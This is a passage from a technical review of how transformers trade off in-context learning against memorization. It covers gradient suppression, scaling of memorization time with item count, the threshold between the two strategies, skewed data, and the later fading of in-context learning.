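$$L \approx \big\langle \log(1+e^{-(\varphi+w)})\big\rangle \approx \big\langle e^{-\varphi}\big\rangle\, e^{-w}.$$

The factor $e^{-w}$ now scales every gradient that reaches the MLP. For an item the MLP has not learned, a copy strength $w$ of 5 cuts the signal from 0.5 to 0.0067. Unless a penalty on large weights holds it down, the copy strength keeps rising at the rate $\langle e^{-\varphi}\rangle e^{-w}$. While little has been memorized, $\langle e^{-\varphi}\rangle$ is near 1, so $e^{-w}$ shrinks roughly as one over the time since the circuit formed. The total signal to the MLP then grows only as the logarithm of that time, so memorization slows drastically but does not stop.

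Nguyen and Reddy derive a check on this picture from the two kinds of test prompt. On an ICL prompt, the loss of a network with a working circuit is about $e^{-w}$. On an IWL prompt there is no copy to find, so the sharpened attention settles on whichever item happens to resemble the query most and passes on its label. That label is right half the time, at almost no loss, and wrong half the time, at a loss of about $w$. The average is $w/2$, which means that

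$$L_{\mathrm{IWL}} \approx -\tfrac12 \log L_{\mathrm{ICL}}.$$

At $w = 5$ the two losses are 2.5 and 0.0067, so on an IWL prompt the network does much worse than an even guess, which has a loss of 0.69. After in-context learning has faded, a similar argument gives the same relation with the two losses exchanged. The full one-layer transformer followed these predictions closely in runs where in-context learning appeared and later faded. This supports the reduced model, but each relation describes a stage when one score dominates, so neither tests whether the scores simply add when both are large.

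### A gate between two predictors

In the Markov-chain task the next state is random, so even a perfect predictor leaves $1-p$ well above zero, and the argument needs another form. Gibson and colleagues treat the network's prediction as a mixture. Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the probabilities that two subcircuits give to the state that actually comes next, and let $\vartheta$, between 0 and 1, be a gate that sets their shares:

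$$p = \vartheta\,p_a + (1-\vartheta)\,p_b, \qquad L = -\log p.$$

The slope of the loss pushes the gate in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial\vartheta} = \frac{p_a-p_b}{p},$$

towards whichever subcircuit currently predicts better. Meanwhile, the gradients that train the first subcircuit carry the factor $\vartheta$, and those that train the second carry $1-\vartheta$. Suppose that $a$ is a memorizing circuit that gives the correct state a probability of 0.4, and $b$ is a half-built induction head that gives it 0.3. The gate moves towards $a$. By the time $\vartheta$ reaches 0.9, the induction head learns from a signal with a prefactor of 0.1, even if its finished form would give the correct state 0.6.

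The effect of an early lead depends on how fast the gate adjusts. If the gate adjusts more slowly than the subcircuits learn, both have time to develop before it settles on one. If it adjusts faster, Gibson and colleagues argue, a small early difference can favour the leading circuit regardless of which would eventually predict better. They add that the outcome can change sharply with $K$ when one circuit forms abruptly, as the statistical induction head does. In their experiments, the induction head's main early competitor is a crude memorizing circuit that identifies the chain from the frequencies of single states.

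They offer this as an intuition, and nobody has derived a single gate of this kind from the full transformer's weights. The early loss of the "repeat the current state" prediction in their symmetry-constrained network is at least one case of a gate changing faster than the circuits it weighs, although no memorizing circuit was involved.

Another theory includes the gate but not the suppression. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines two predictors. The in-weights predictor is a table with one entry per query. The in-context predictor averages the labels in the prompt, weighting each by how closely its item resembles the query. The gate can take a different value for every input, and it selects the predictor with the lower expected error on new data. Because that error isn't available during training, the paper instead uses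 a learned selection rule whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

The choice then turns on how much data each predictor has had. With $C$ possible labels, the table's excess loss on a query that has occurred $n$ times is about

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log n}{n}.$$

The in-context predictor can handle a new query, but its loss has a floor because the theory limits how sharply attention can separate relevant items from irrelevant ones. With ten labels and eight labelled items in the prompt, four of them irrelevant, the paper's bound puts this floor at about 0.13 for the settings in its illustration. By the formula above, the table's loss falls below this floor after the query has occurred roughly 200 times.

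In the theory, each predictor trains on its own loss, so the success of one does not slow the other. The theory also leaves out how long the in-context predictor takes to learn, which a kinetic account has to explain. If both predictors always learned at full speed, a network that had memorized its training items should still contain a working in-context circuit, whereas suppression predicts that the circuit would be missing. The memorizing networks of Nguyen and Reddy fail on new items, but a network with an intact circuit and a gate stuck on the wrong setting would get the same score. The attention patterns measured by Gibson and colleagues are better evidence. In networks that memorized their chains from the start, the second layer never developed the induction pattern, so the circuit was missing rather than unused.

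The theory of Bryan Chan and colleagues still has an advantage, because it gives each input a separate gate value. Nguyen and Reddy's reduced model has one copy strength for all items, so it cannot rely on the weights for familiar items while relying on the prompt for rare ones. Real transformers can do this, and whether they do depends on the data.

### How much signal the data leave over

In both models, the induction circuit learns from the prediction error that stored associations leave. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, calculate the size of this error. Their network has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP. Each prompt lists pairs of tokens and then repeats the first token of one pair, and the network must predict the second token of that pair.

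Tokens are either common or rare. Each common token has a usual partner, which the network can store in its output weights, but with probability $f_v$ the token is paired with a different one, just as "Alan" usually precedes "Turing" in computer science books but occasionally precedes another surname. Rare tokens make up a share $f_r$ of the data and never recur in later prompts, so the network can find their partners only in the current prompt.

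Only four of the 28 directions analyzed grew appreciably during training. Three build the induction head, and the fourth stores the usual pairs. To confirm these roles, the researchers took a trained network and kept only the directions for one role at a time. With only the three induction directions, ICL accuracy was 0.75, against 0.77 for the intact network, and removing any one of the three reduced it to 0.05 or less. With only the fourth direction, IWL accuracy was 0.99, against 0.22 for the intact network, presumably because the intact network's induction head copied irrelevant tokens when the prompt held no match, as in Nguyen and Reddy's calculation.

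The stored pairs form first, as a single direction suffices for them. After that, the signal to the induction head depends on the query:

| Query | Share of the data | With $f_r = f_v = 0.1$ | Signal to the induction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | $f_r$ | 10% | Unchanged |
| Common token, usual partner | $(1-f_r)(1-f_v)$ | 81% | Close to zero |
| Common token, other partner | $(1-f_r)f_v$ | 9% | Almost unchanged |

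Adding the first and last rows gives the theorem. Stored associations multiply the average gradient of the induction circuit by

$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v.$$

With $f_r = f_v = 0.1$, the fraction of the gradient that remains is $0.1 + 0.9\times0.1 = 0.19$. Under plain gradient descent, a constant factor of 0.19 would make the circuit take about five times as long to form.

In the last row of the table, a confident wrong answer hardly increases the error because the vocabulary is large. Before the induction head works, the correct token's probability $p$ is already near zero, so $1-p$ is close to 1 and cannot rise much. With only two labels, a confident wrong answer would roughly double the error, from 0.5 to nearly 1.

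A second theorem shows the effect of burstiness: if the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in the prompt, the induction circuit's gradient is $b$ times as large as with one occurrence. This is because each copy contributes the same signal, while the contributions of irrelevant pairs average out to zero. The result holds when irrelevant pairs far outnumber the copies, with a relative error of order $b/N$ for $N$ pairs. The two factors multiply, so three occurrences would raise the gradient from 19% to 57% of its value on an all-rare data set with single occurrences.

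Both theorems concern population gradients, which average over all possible prompts and so ignore the noise of finite batches. They also assume fixed, mutually orthogonal token vectors and fixed matrices that determine what each head writes. The first theorem also requires that the network has fully memorized the common pairs, the vocabulary is very large, and the query's usual partner does not appear elsewhere in the prompt by chance.

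Musat and colleagues show that dropping the last of these assumptions adds an error of order $N(1-f_r)$ divided by the number of common tokens. Their experiments use four pairs and 16 common tokens, so at $f_r = 0.1$ the error would be of order 0.2, about as large as the factor of 0.19 itself. The formula is therefore least reliable for small vocabularies made up mostly of common tokens, where it predicts the strongest suppression. The main experiment is a weak test of the formula because 90% of its tokens were rare, so the theorem would leave at least 90% of the gradient intact.

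### Why some data favour in-context learning

The experiments that first connected these statistics to in-context learning came four years before the theorems. Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts of eight labelled character images and a query image. In the standard design, each class had one fixed label. In a bursty prompt, the query's class and a second class each appeared three times, so the network could not succeed by naming the most frequent label. In the remaining prompts, the images came at random from all classes.

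As the proportion of bursty prompts rose, in-context learning improved and in-weights learning declined. The theorem on burstiness predicts effects in the same direction, but for a slightly different change. With 1,600 classes, only about 1 in 200 random prompts of eight images contains the query's class, so most non-bursty prompts give an induction circuit nothing to copy. Making more prompts bursty mainly increases the number of prompts with any match, whereas $b$ counts the copies in a prompt that has one. Three copies among eight pairs is also far from the regime where the factor $b$ is accurate. For language models, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) similarly separates how often a token that was followed by B comes back from how reliably B follows it again, and trains one model for each combination. In the task of Musat and colleagues,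 B always follows it again.

The number of classes had a similar effect. When 90% of prompts were bursty, going from 100 classes to 1,600 strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. A further increase to 12,800, made by rotating and flipping the images, continued both trends, though it also gave a few images more than one label because some characters look the same after a rotation or flip. More classes make each class rarer, which slows memorization, so the induction circuit keeps getting a training signal for longer. But rarity does not fully explain the effect, because even after the same number of exposures per class, the network with 1,600 classes had memorized much less than networks with fewer. Gradient suppression is a plausible reason, since another exposure adds little to memorization once the induction circuit already gives the right answer. The experiment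 does not rule out that 1,600 classes are simply harder to store.

Two further changes made the stored answer less reliable. In one, each class had several possible labels, and each prompt used one of them, chosen at random, throughout. If a class has two equally likely labels, a network relying only on its weights can pick the right one just half the time, but the prompt shows which label applies. In-context learning grew stronger as the number of labels per class increased. This change is the closest match to $f_v$ in the theorem.

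In the other experiment, the researchers varied the images within a class, from a single fixed image, through the same image with added noise, to 20 drawings by different people. This variation also favoured in-context learning, which surprised them because it makes both matching and memorizing harder. Musat and colleagues cite the result in support of their $f_v$, but the label never changed in this experiment. More likely, variation favoured in-context learning because it delayed memorization more than it delayed the induction circuit, so the error signal lasted longer. Bryan Chan and colleagues found something similar in a two-layer transformer trained on noisy vectors. At a low noise level, in-context learning disappeared as the training set grew, but at twice that level it persisted. They conclude that the data's distribution matters because it affects how easily the model can learn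 the in-weights solution.

None of these uniform data sets produced a network that was good at both strategies. Stephanie Chan and colleagues produced such a network by making some classes much more common than others. They used 12,800 classes and gave the class of rank $r$ a frequency proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$, a Zipf distribution. With $\alpha = 0$, where all classes are equally frequent, the network learned only in context. Raising $\alpha$ improved its memory for the ten most common classes but eventually eliminated in-context learning. Near $\alpha = 1$, roughly the value for words in natural languages, the network did well both at learning in context and at remembering the common classes. It did not memorize the rare classes at any value of $\alpha$.

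The theorem of Musat and colleagues may explain why the two can coexist. Common classes lose their influence on the induction circuit once the network can answer them from its weights, but the many rare classes keep producing errors that the circuit can learn from. These rare classes can also prevent memorization from ever being complete. When the distribution is very steep, they almost disappear from the data. At $\alpha = 3$, three classes account for 97% of the data, which leaves little for an induction circuit to learn from. Bryan Chan and colleagues saw the same division within a single network trained on five common and five rare classes. Larger training sets removed in-context learning for the common classes first, so at intermediate sizes the network answered common queries from its weights and rare ones from the prompt.

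## How memorization time grows with the number of items, and where the boundary falls

Whether the induction circuit ever forms depends on the total error the MLP accumulates while memorizing the training set. Nguyen and Reddy convert this total into a memorization time, measure how that time grows with the number of items $K$, and use the result to predict where the boundary between memorizing and generalizing should fall.

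### A memorization time without a cutoff

One could time memorization by waiting until accuracy passes some level, say 95%, but the choice of level would be arbitrary. Nguyen and Reddy instead add up the error over the whole of training:

$$I_K(t) = 2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt'.$$

Here $c_1$ is again the MLP's average probability for the wrong label. It starts at one half, so the factor of 2 makes $I_K(t)$ equal to $t$ until the MLP begins to learn. After that, $I_K(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, and if memorization succeeds it levels off at a final value, $I_K(\infty)$.

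This final value can be read as a memorization time. If an MLP learns nothing for 200 units of time and then memorizes every label at once, $c_1$ is one half until that moment and zero afterwards, so $I_K(\infty)$ is 200. Real memorization is gradual, but if the error decays exponentially, as $c_1 = \tfrac12 e^{-t/T}$, the final value is the time constant $T$.

The definition works only if the integral converges, which perfect accuracy does not guarantee. If $c_1$ falls only as $1/t$, the integral keeps growing as $\log t$. This happens in a model with a single trainable weight, because under the logistic loss its score for the correct label grows only as $\log t$. Nguyen and Reddy found that the error of their three-layer MLP decays fast enough for the integral to stay finite. A finite run cannot fully establish convergence, but logarithmic growth would make little difference over a training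 run of ordinary length.

### The measured law

The attention head barely affects memorization before its own onset, so Nguyen and Reddy could measure $I_K$ on MLPs trained alone. They used the same random items, the same 512 hidden units per layer and the same training settings as in their transformer, and varied $K$ from 500 to 50,000. Three random seeds gave almost identical curves. The researchers confirmed near-perfect memorization for sets of up to 10,000 items. The final values followed a power law,

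$$I_K(\infty) \propto K^{\nu}, \qquad \nu \approx 0.7.$$

Doubling the number of items multiplies the memorization time by $2^{0.7} \approx 1.62$, and ten times as many items take about five times as long.

The exponent is below 1, which is odd. Each training prompt has one query, so doubling the number of items halves how often each one is the query. If the MLP needed a fixed number of appearances to memorize an item's label, the memorization time would double. It grows by a factor of only 1.62, so each item needs about 19% fewer appearances in the larger set, even though the labels are random, so one item's label carries no information about another's.

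Nguyen and Reddy measure the exponent but do not derive it, and they know of no theory that predicts how an MLP's scores depend on both $t$ and $K$.

### Where the two times meet

Let $t_{\mathrm{ICL}} \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}$ be the formation time when nothing can be memorized. With memorization under way, the circuit forms at the moment when $I_K(t)$ reaches this value. Since $I_K(t)$ only increases and never passes $I_K(\infty)$, the circuit forms if and only if

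$$t_{\mathrm{ICL}} < I_K(\infty).$$

Each side is the time one circuit would need if the other were absent. The comparison still predicts the outcome when they train together, because $I_K$ already includes the slowing effect of memorization.

The threshold $K^*$ is the value of $K$ at which the two sides are equal. Writing the measured law as $I_K(\infty) = A K^{\nu}$ gives

$$K^* = \left(\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{A}\,N e^{-\beta_0}\right)^{1/\nu} \propto\; N^{1/\nu}\,e^{-\beta_0/\nu}.$$

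The theory determines the unit of time only up to a constant, so it does not determine $A$. It predicts how the threshold changes with the conditions, but an experiment must supply one value to start from. In the standard setting, with $N = 100$, the measured threshold is near 10,000 items. Doubling the context length should multiply it by $2^{1/0.7} \approx 2.7$, to about 27,000.

The initial match strength $\beta_0$ matters just as much. A shift of 0.5 changes $K^*$ by a factor of $e^{0.5/0.7} \approx 2.04$. If a run starting at $\beta_0 = 0$ generalizes from 10,000 items, a run starting at 0.5 generalizes from about 4,900, and a run starting at −0.5 from about 20,400. Each run therefore has its own threshold, and averaging over seeds gives a typical one.

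### Testing the exponent

The derivation relies on the reduced model, but Nguyen and Reddy tested the result on their full one-layer transformer. There the attention head's output passes through the same MLP that processes the query, so the architecture does not separate the two solutions. At each of several context lengths, they trained networks on many values of $K$, fitted a sigmoid to the final in-context accuracy, and took $K^*$ from the fit. The threshold grew as $N^{1.41}$, compared with a predicted exponent of $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$.

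The prediction came from MLPs that had no attention head and were trained without prompts, yet it describes how a transformer responds to longer prompts. It also favours the kinetic account over the capacity account, because a longer prompt slows learning of the induction circuit without reducing the MLP's storage capacity.

The two numbers are this close partly by luck. Nguyen and Reddy give $\nu$ as 0.7, rounded to one decimal place, so its value could be anywhere between 0.65 and 0.75 and the prediction anywhere from 1.33 to 1.54. Even so, the measured exponent is far from both 0, the value for a fixed storage limit, and 1, the value if memorization time were proportional to $K$.

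### Early or never

Near the threshold, the theory also predicts when the circuit should appear. Suppose again that the MLP's error decays exponentially, and write $M$ for $I_K(\infty)$. Then $I_K(t) = M(1-e^{-t/M})$, and the circuit forms at

$$t = -M\,\ln\!\left(1-\frac{t_{\mathrm{ICL}}}{M}\right).$$

| $t_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ as a share of $M$ | When the circuit forms |
|---|---|
| 50% | $0.7M$ |
| 80% | $1.6M$ |
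| 95% | $3.0M$ |
| 99% | $4.6M$ |
| 100% or more | Never |

A run forms the circuit later than $3M$ only if $t_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ is between 95% and 100% of $M$, which corresponds to a range of only 0.05 in $\beta_0$. Random initialization seldom produces a value in this range, so most runs should either form the circuit fairly early or never form it.

Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 seeds with $K = 9{,}666$, for up to roughly 450,000 steps each. As predicted, some runs acquired in-context learning early, and the rest still had not acquired it when training ended.

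The split by itself is weak evidence for the kinetic account, because we would expect one under any theory with two stable outcomes and a random starting point, and Kirsch and colleagues had already seen the same pattern in a different task. The timing of the onsets is more informative. If a shortage of storage had left some error in every run, there would still have been a signal for learning an induction circuit, and onsets should have continued throughout training. They did not, which suggests that memorization used up the signal.

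### How far the exponent carries over

All of these tests use one network design, one MLP width, two possible labels, and random items that hardly resemble one another. With more labels, the MLP would have to store more information per item. If the items resembled one another, learning one label could help or hinder learning another. The assumption that the two circuits are independent is supported up to the moment of onset, because a theory built on it gives the right scaling for a network in which they could interact. It may fail where memorization and copying need the same weights. Nguyen and Reddy say that capacity may set the boundary in other settings.

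The finding that larger sets need fewer appearances per item does hold elsewhere. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 images with random labels. The number of passes through the data needed to reach 95% training accuracy was close to

$$a + \frac{b}{K},$$

with $a \approx 35$ and $b$ between 72,000 and 78,000. By this formula, the smallest set takes about 59 passes and the largest about 36. The effect also appeared when random pixels replaced the images, so it does not depend on features that natural images share. It disappeared for the larger random-pixel sets when the researchers increased the batch size and learning rate along with $K$, which kept the number of updates per pass constant. Part of the benefit thus seems to come from the extra updates that other items supply.

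Under this formula, the total number of training steps is proportional to $aK + b$ rather than to a power of $K$, so 16 times as many images take about 10 times as many steps, compared with 7 times under $K^{0.7}$. Growth becomes nearly linear for large sets. If memorization followed this form in the item-label task, the threshold exponent $1/\nu$ would fall towards 1 as $K$ increased. Attri and Guth offer the formula only as a description of their data, which come from one run per configuration.

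The effect may occur because networks get better at memorizing with practice. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, some far more common than others. Rarer sequences took longer to learn but needed fewer presentations. For the sequence of rank $r$, the number of presentations fell as $r^{-0.7}$ in 12-layer networks and as $r^{-0.85}$ in one-layer networks. To check that training was responsible, they replaced all the sequences with new random ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer network learned some of the new sequences from a single presentation.

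Improvement of this kind would produce an exponent below 1. Suppose that the amount a network stores per presentation grows as $t^{b}$. By time $t$, each of $K$ equally common items has had a share $1/K$ of a total that grows as $t^{b+1}$, so the memorization time is proportional to

$$K^{1/(1+b)}.$$

An exponent of 0.7 corresponds to $b \approx 0.43$. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that $b$ is between 2 and 6, which would put the exponent at about one third or lower. Practice can therefore explain the direction of the effect, but its strength varies a lot between networks. The mechanism must also differ somewhat. In the one-layer transformers, attention heads learned a reusable way to pass on which sequence the network was reading, and the MLP stored the sequences. An MLP trained alone has no attention heads, so any improvement must come from its own layers.

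In other cases the growth is linear. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) analyzes diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and derives a memorization time proportional to the number of training examples. For the topic task, in which each document draws its words from one of $K$ fixed topics, Cagnetta and Christensen derive both sides of the comparison, though they count training data instead of training time. With a vocabulary of $V$ words, memorizing means estimating about $KV$ probabilities, and the memorizing predictor emerges only after the training words outnumber them. The counting rule has about $V^2$ numbers to learn whatever $K$ is, and it becomes available after roughly $V^2/2G$ words, where $G$ is the average amount by which it lowers the loss per word, compared with guessing uniformly. In-context learning therefore comes first if

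$$K \gg \frac{V}{2G}.$$

One-layer transformers followed both scales without any fitted constants.

In the topic model, longer documents make counting more useful, which raises $G$ and lowers the threshold, whereas longer prompts raise the threshold in the item-label task. The topic-model argument concerns how much information the data provide and includes no delay while a circuit forms, so a threshold in $K$ can arise without the slow start that makes $t_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ grow with $N$. The dependence on $N$ is therefore a better test of the kinetic account than the existence of a threshold.

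### When the network runs out of room

The condition $t_{\mathrm{ICL}} < I_K(\infty)$ also covers the capacity account, which is the case where $I_K(t)$ grows without limit. Nguyen and Reddy call a network in this case capacity-constrained. Its induction circuit may still take a long time to form. If the MLP's average error levels off at 0.01, $I_K(t)$ grows at 2% of its initial rate, and a circuit that would form in 251 units of time without memorization may take up to about 12,500.

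Let $K_{cc}$ be the smallest number of items at which this happens. Above $K_{cc}$ the network must eventually generalize, so the threshold is at most $K_{cc}$. In the purely kinetic case, $I_K(\infty)$ is finite at the threshold, and the network generalizes even though it has enough capacity to memorize the items.

A rough estimate suggests that the standard setting uses little of the network's capacity. An MLP with three layers of weights and 512 hidden units has about 300,000 parameters. Nguyen and colleagues measured a capacity of 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter in their transformers. If the MLP is similar, it can hold 150,000 to 300,000 bits, so 10,000 binary labels use at most 7% of its capacity.

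Capacity can still affect the race long before the network runs out of it. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers of many sizes on random labels. They found that the number of passes needed to memorize a set depended almost entirely on the fraction $f$ of the network's capacity that the set fills, and grew roughly as $e^{11f}$ for $f$ between 0.02 and 0.51. A set that fills half the capacity takes about 150 times as many passes as one that fills a twentieth.

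In these transformers, adding items to a network of fixed size makes each one harder to memorize, whereas Attri and Guth found the opposite. A plausible explanation is that their networks, with several million weights, used little of their capacity even with 50,000 labels, so learning one item made the others easier to learn more than it reduced the space for them. The power law of Nguyen and Reddy must break down at some point, because $K^{0.7}$ is finite for every $K$ while $I_K(\infty)$ becomes infinite at $K_{cc}$. The exponent of 0.7 describes set sizes well below that limit. A larger network can therefore have a higher kinetic threshold simply because the same items fill less of it and it memorizes them faster.

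Song and Ye also used their measurements to predict the outcome of a race. Their networks learned division modulo a prime number, which a network can either memorize or compute by a general rule stored in its weights. Small networks generalized at once, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the training set. As size increased, memorization sped up more than generalization did. Across ten primes, the size at which the two measured times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the size from which every run memorized first, although the second size was about a third smaller. This task involves no induction circuit, so the result supports the general idea of a race more than the particular formula for $K^*$.

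### When items differ in frequency

So far every item has been equally common. If item frequencies instead follow a Zipf distribution, the item of rank $r$ appears with a frequency proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. Nguyen and Reddy remark that $I_K(t)$ can then diverge for $\alpha \le 1$, even if the network has ample capacity, because rare items that it has not memorized dominate the loss.

The boundary falls at $\alpha = 1$ because of how much of the data the rare items make up. At $\alpha = 2$, the ten most common items account for about 94% of the data however many others there are. At $\alpha = 1$, they account for 30% when $K$ is 10,000 and 20% when $K$ is a million, and their share approaches zero as $K$ grows. Kunstner and Bach (2025) prove a related result in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, for a linear model that predicts each word from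 the one before it. To reduce the excess loss to a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of its initial value, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows as $K^{\alpha}$ for $\alpha < 1$ and as $K^{1-\varepsilon}$ for $\alpha = 1$, where $K$ is the vocabulary size. For $\alpha > 1$, the number does not depend on $K$. With sign descent, a simple stand-in for the Adam optimizer, the number of steps at $\alpha = 1$ grows only as $\sqrt{K}$.

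For a finite training set, however, the divergence cannot be literal. Even the rarest item turns up eventually, and an MLP with enough room will memorize it. A simple calculation shows what the skew does instead. Suppose that the MLP knows nothing about an item until it has been the query a certain number of times, and everything afterwards. If the item appears with probability $p_r$, this takes a time $m/p_r$, where $m$ is the same for all items. Until then the item adds $p_r/2$ to $c_1$, so over the whole of training it contributes

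$$2\cdot\frac{p_r}{2}\cdot\frac{m}{p_r} = m$$

to $I_K(\infty)$. The frequency cancels. Common and rare items contribute equally, and $I_K(\infty) = mK$ for any distribution.

In this picture, skew changes when the error signal arrives but not its total. With very many items and $\alpha \le 1$, the error stays near one half for a long time and the induction circuit forms almost undisturbed. With $\alpha > 1$, the MLP soon learns the items that make up most of the data, and $I_K(t)$ then grows only as $t^{1/\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 2$, a circuit that requires twice as much signal takes four times as long to form. A steep distribution could therefore delay in-context learning beyond the end of any practical run without strictly ruling it out.

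In the experiments of Stephanie Chan and colleagues, in-context learning declined as $\alpha$ rose, even though the rare classes stayed unmemorized. Nguyen and Reddy cite these experiments as evidence that skewed data favour in-context learning. The calculation above gives a reason for the decline. With skewed data, the network memorizes the common classes early, and because these make up much of the data, the error that the induction circuit learns from shrinks sooner than it would with uniform frequencies. Assuming a fixed $m$ probably also makes skewed data look more favourable to in-context learning than they are. If rarer items need fewer presentations, as Nguyen and colleagues found, each contributes less than $m$, and the induction circuit has less error to learn from than $mK$ implies.

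## Why in-context learning can fade after it has won

The condition $t_{\mathrm{ICL}} < I_K(\infty)$ determines whether the induction circuit forms, but not whether the network keeps relying on it. The finished circuit slows memorization without stopping it, so a network that trains for long enough may go back to answering from its weights. Researchers call this transience.

### The discovery of transience

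Singh and colleagues discovered the effect in 2023 by training Stephanie Chan and colleagues' 12-layer transformer for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. Every prompt contained three labelled images from the query's class, so the model could answer every training query by copying a label from the prompt. In-context accuracy still peaked and then declined, while the training loss kept falling.

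The network was not overfitting to particular prompts, because the images and labels allow about $10^{27}$ prompts and practically none came up twice. Only the classes and their labels recurred.

Making the network deeper did not prevent the decline, and an 18-layer network reached a lower peak than the 12-layer one. In-context learning lasted longer in wider networks and with more classes. Given 256,000 image-label pairs, 12,800 classes of 20 images preserved it better than 1,600 classes of 160. A Zipf distribution with $\alpha = 1$ delayed the peak and made the decline more gradual. With token vectors from the LLaMA language models in place of images, in-context learning faded in every data set, and sooner than with images.

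L2 regularization, a form of weight decay that adds the squared weights to the loss and so pulls every weight towards zero, could prevent the fading. Increasing its strength flattened the decline until in-context learning lasted to the end of training. In some of these runs, in-weights learning faded instead. Above a strength of 0.0001, in-context learning became transient again, and the network also failed to memorize.

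Singh and colleagues also applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. In-context learning still faded when they applied the decay only to the attention layers, but applying it to the MLPs or the image encoder reduced the fading. They concluded that the network stores its memorized labels outside the attention layers, and that these labels displace in-context learning.

### A copy strength that shrinks

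Nguyen and Reddy derive fading from a conflict between the remaining error and weight decay. Once the induction circuit has formed, the loss in their reduced model is about $c_3 e^{-w}$, where $w$ is the copy strength and $c_3 = \langle e^{-\varphi}\rangle$ measures how much the MLP has still to memorize. It starts near 1 and falls towards zero. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$ on the copy strength, the loss becomes

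$$L \approx c_3\,e^{-w} + \tfrac12\lambda w^2,$$

and gradient descent changes $w$ at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = c_3\,e^{-w} - \lambda w.$$

The first term pushes $w$ up, because a stronger copying signal still reduces the error. The second pulls it down. The MLP changes so slowly at this stage that $w$ has time to settle where the two terms cancel:

$$w\,e^{w} = \frac{c_3}{\lambda}.$$

As memorization lowers $c_3$, the balance point moves down. For $\lambda = 0.001$:

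| Still unmemorized, $c_3$ | Copy strength, $w$ | Prediction loss, $c_3e^{-w}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 0.0052 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.0034 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 0.0017 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.00057 |

In the first row, the circuit has just formed, and memorization continues at roughly a hundredth of its normal speed. As the MLP memorizes more items, $w$ falls, which strengthens the error signal from the items it hasn't yet learned. The prediction loss falls throughout, as it did in the experiments of Singh and colleagues.

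By the time $c_3$ is about as small as $\lambda$, $w$ has dropped below 1 and in-context learning has faded. In Nguyen and Reddy's tests of MLPs trained alone, $c_3$ fell below $10^{-5}$, so even weak decay could eventually make in-context learning fade.

Accuracy on new items may drop well before $w$ gets that low. An MLP that has memorized its training set also gives large scores to unfamiliar items, but with arbitrary signs. Suppose all training items have the same score $\varphi$, so that $c_3 = e^{-\varphi}$, and new items get scores of the same magnitude. For $\lambda = 0.001$, $\varphi$ overtakes $w$ when both are about 2.9 and $c_3$ is still 0.054. From then on, the MLP's arbitrary score outweighs the copied label whenever the two conflict, and accuracy on new items falls to chance. In a real network the scores vary from item to item, so the decline would be more gradual.

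Nguyen and Reddy tested the theory in two ways on their full one-layer transformer. In one test, the relation between the ICL and IWL losses held both before and after fading. This shows that control passes from the copying score to the memorized one. It does not show that weight decay causes the change, because the relation does not contain $\lambda$.

The other test varied the weight decay on the attention layer. In runs where in-context accuracy reached 99% and later fell back to 90%, stronger decay made the fall happen earlier in training. Some runs never reached 99%, and others reached it but did not fall to 90% before training ended. The trend agrees with the theory, but almost any account would predict that penalizing attention weights weakens a circuit made of them.

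### Cases that weight decay does not explain

In the reduced model, in-context learning fades only if weight decay is applied to the attention part, because the copy strength otherwise never shrinks. The full one-layer transformer showed the same fading as long as Nguyen and Reddy regularized its attention head more heavily than its MLP.

This fits what Singh and colleagues found when they applied decay to separate parts of the network. Decay on the MLP can stop memorization while $c_3$ is still large, so the copying circuit can still reduce the loss. Applying the same decay to the whole network weakens the copying circuit but also hinders memorization, so it could either help or hurt in-context learning overall. Nguyen and Reddy add that a transformer may pass the attention head's output through the MLP, in which case decay on the MLP could slow both memorization and in-context learning.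 They suggest that such effects may explain why regularization preserved in-context learning in the larger networks.

However, the theory does not fit the original discovery, where in-context learning faded without any regularization. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) saw the same decline on the same characters, again without weight decay, in four seeds trained for 40 million steps. So although weight decay can cause fading, it can't be the only cause.

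Another explanation, suggested by Singh and colleagues, is that attention never puts all its weight on the matching item, so copying leaves a small error that memorization can remove. In the theory of Bryan Chan and colleagues, too, the error from stored associations eventually falls below the minimum error of the in-context predictor. A tiny difference in loss could then make in-context learning fade over millions of steps, even without weight decay.

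In some tasks, memorizing has a clear advantage from the start. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on the regression task. At intermediate values of $K$, the networks first approached the general rule, ridge regression, and later specialized to their training tasks, so the error on new tasks fell and then rose. The specialized predictor has the lower training loss for any finite $K$, which is enough to explain the eventual switch. Carroll and colleagues attribute the earlier appearance of the general rule to a changing trade-off between loss and complexity.

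In-context learning can fade without an induction circuit. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports fading in a one-layer transformer that predicts draws from an urn and never forms induction heads. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, also find it in random-feature networks, where no circuit can develop because the internal features stay fixed.

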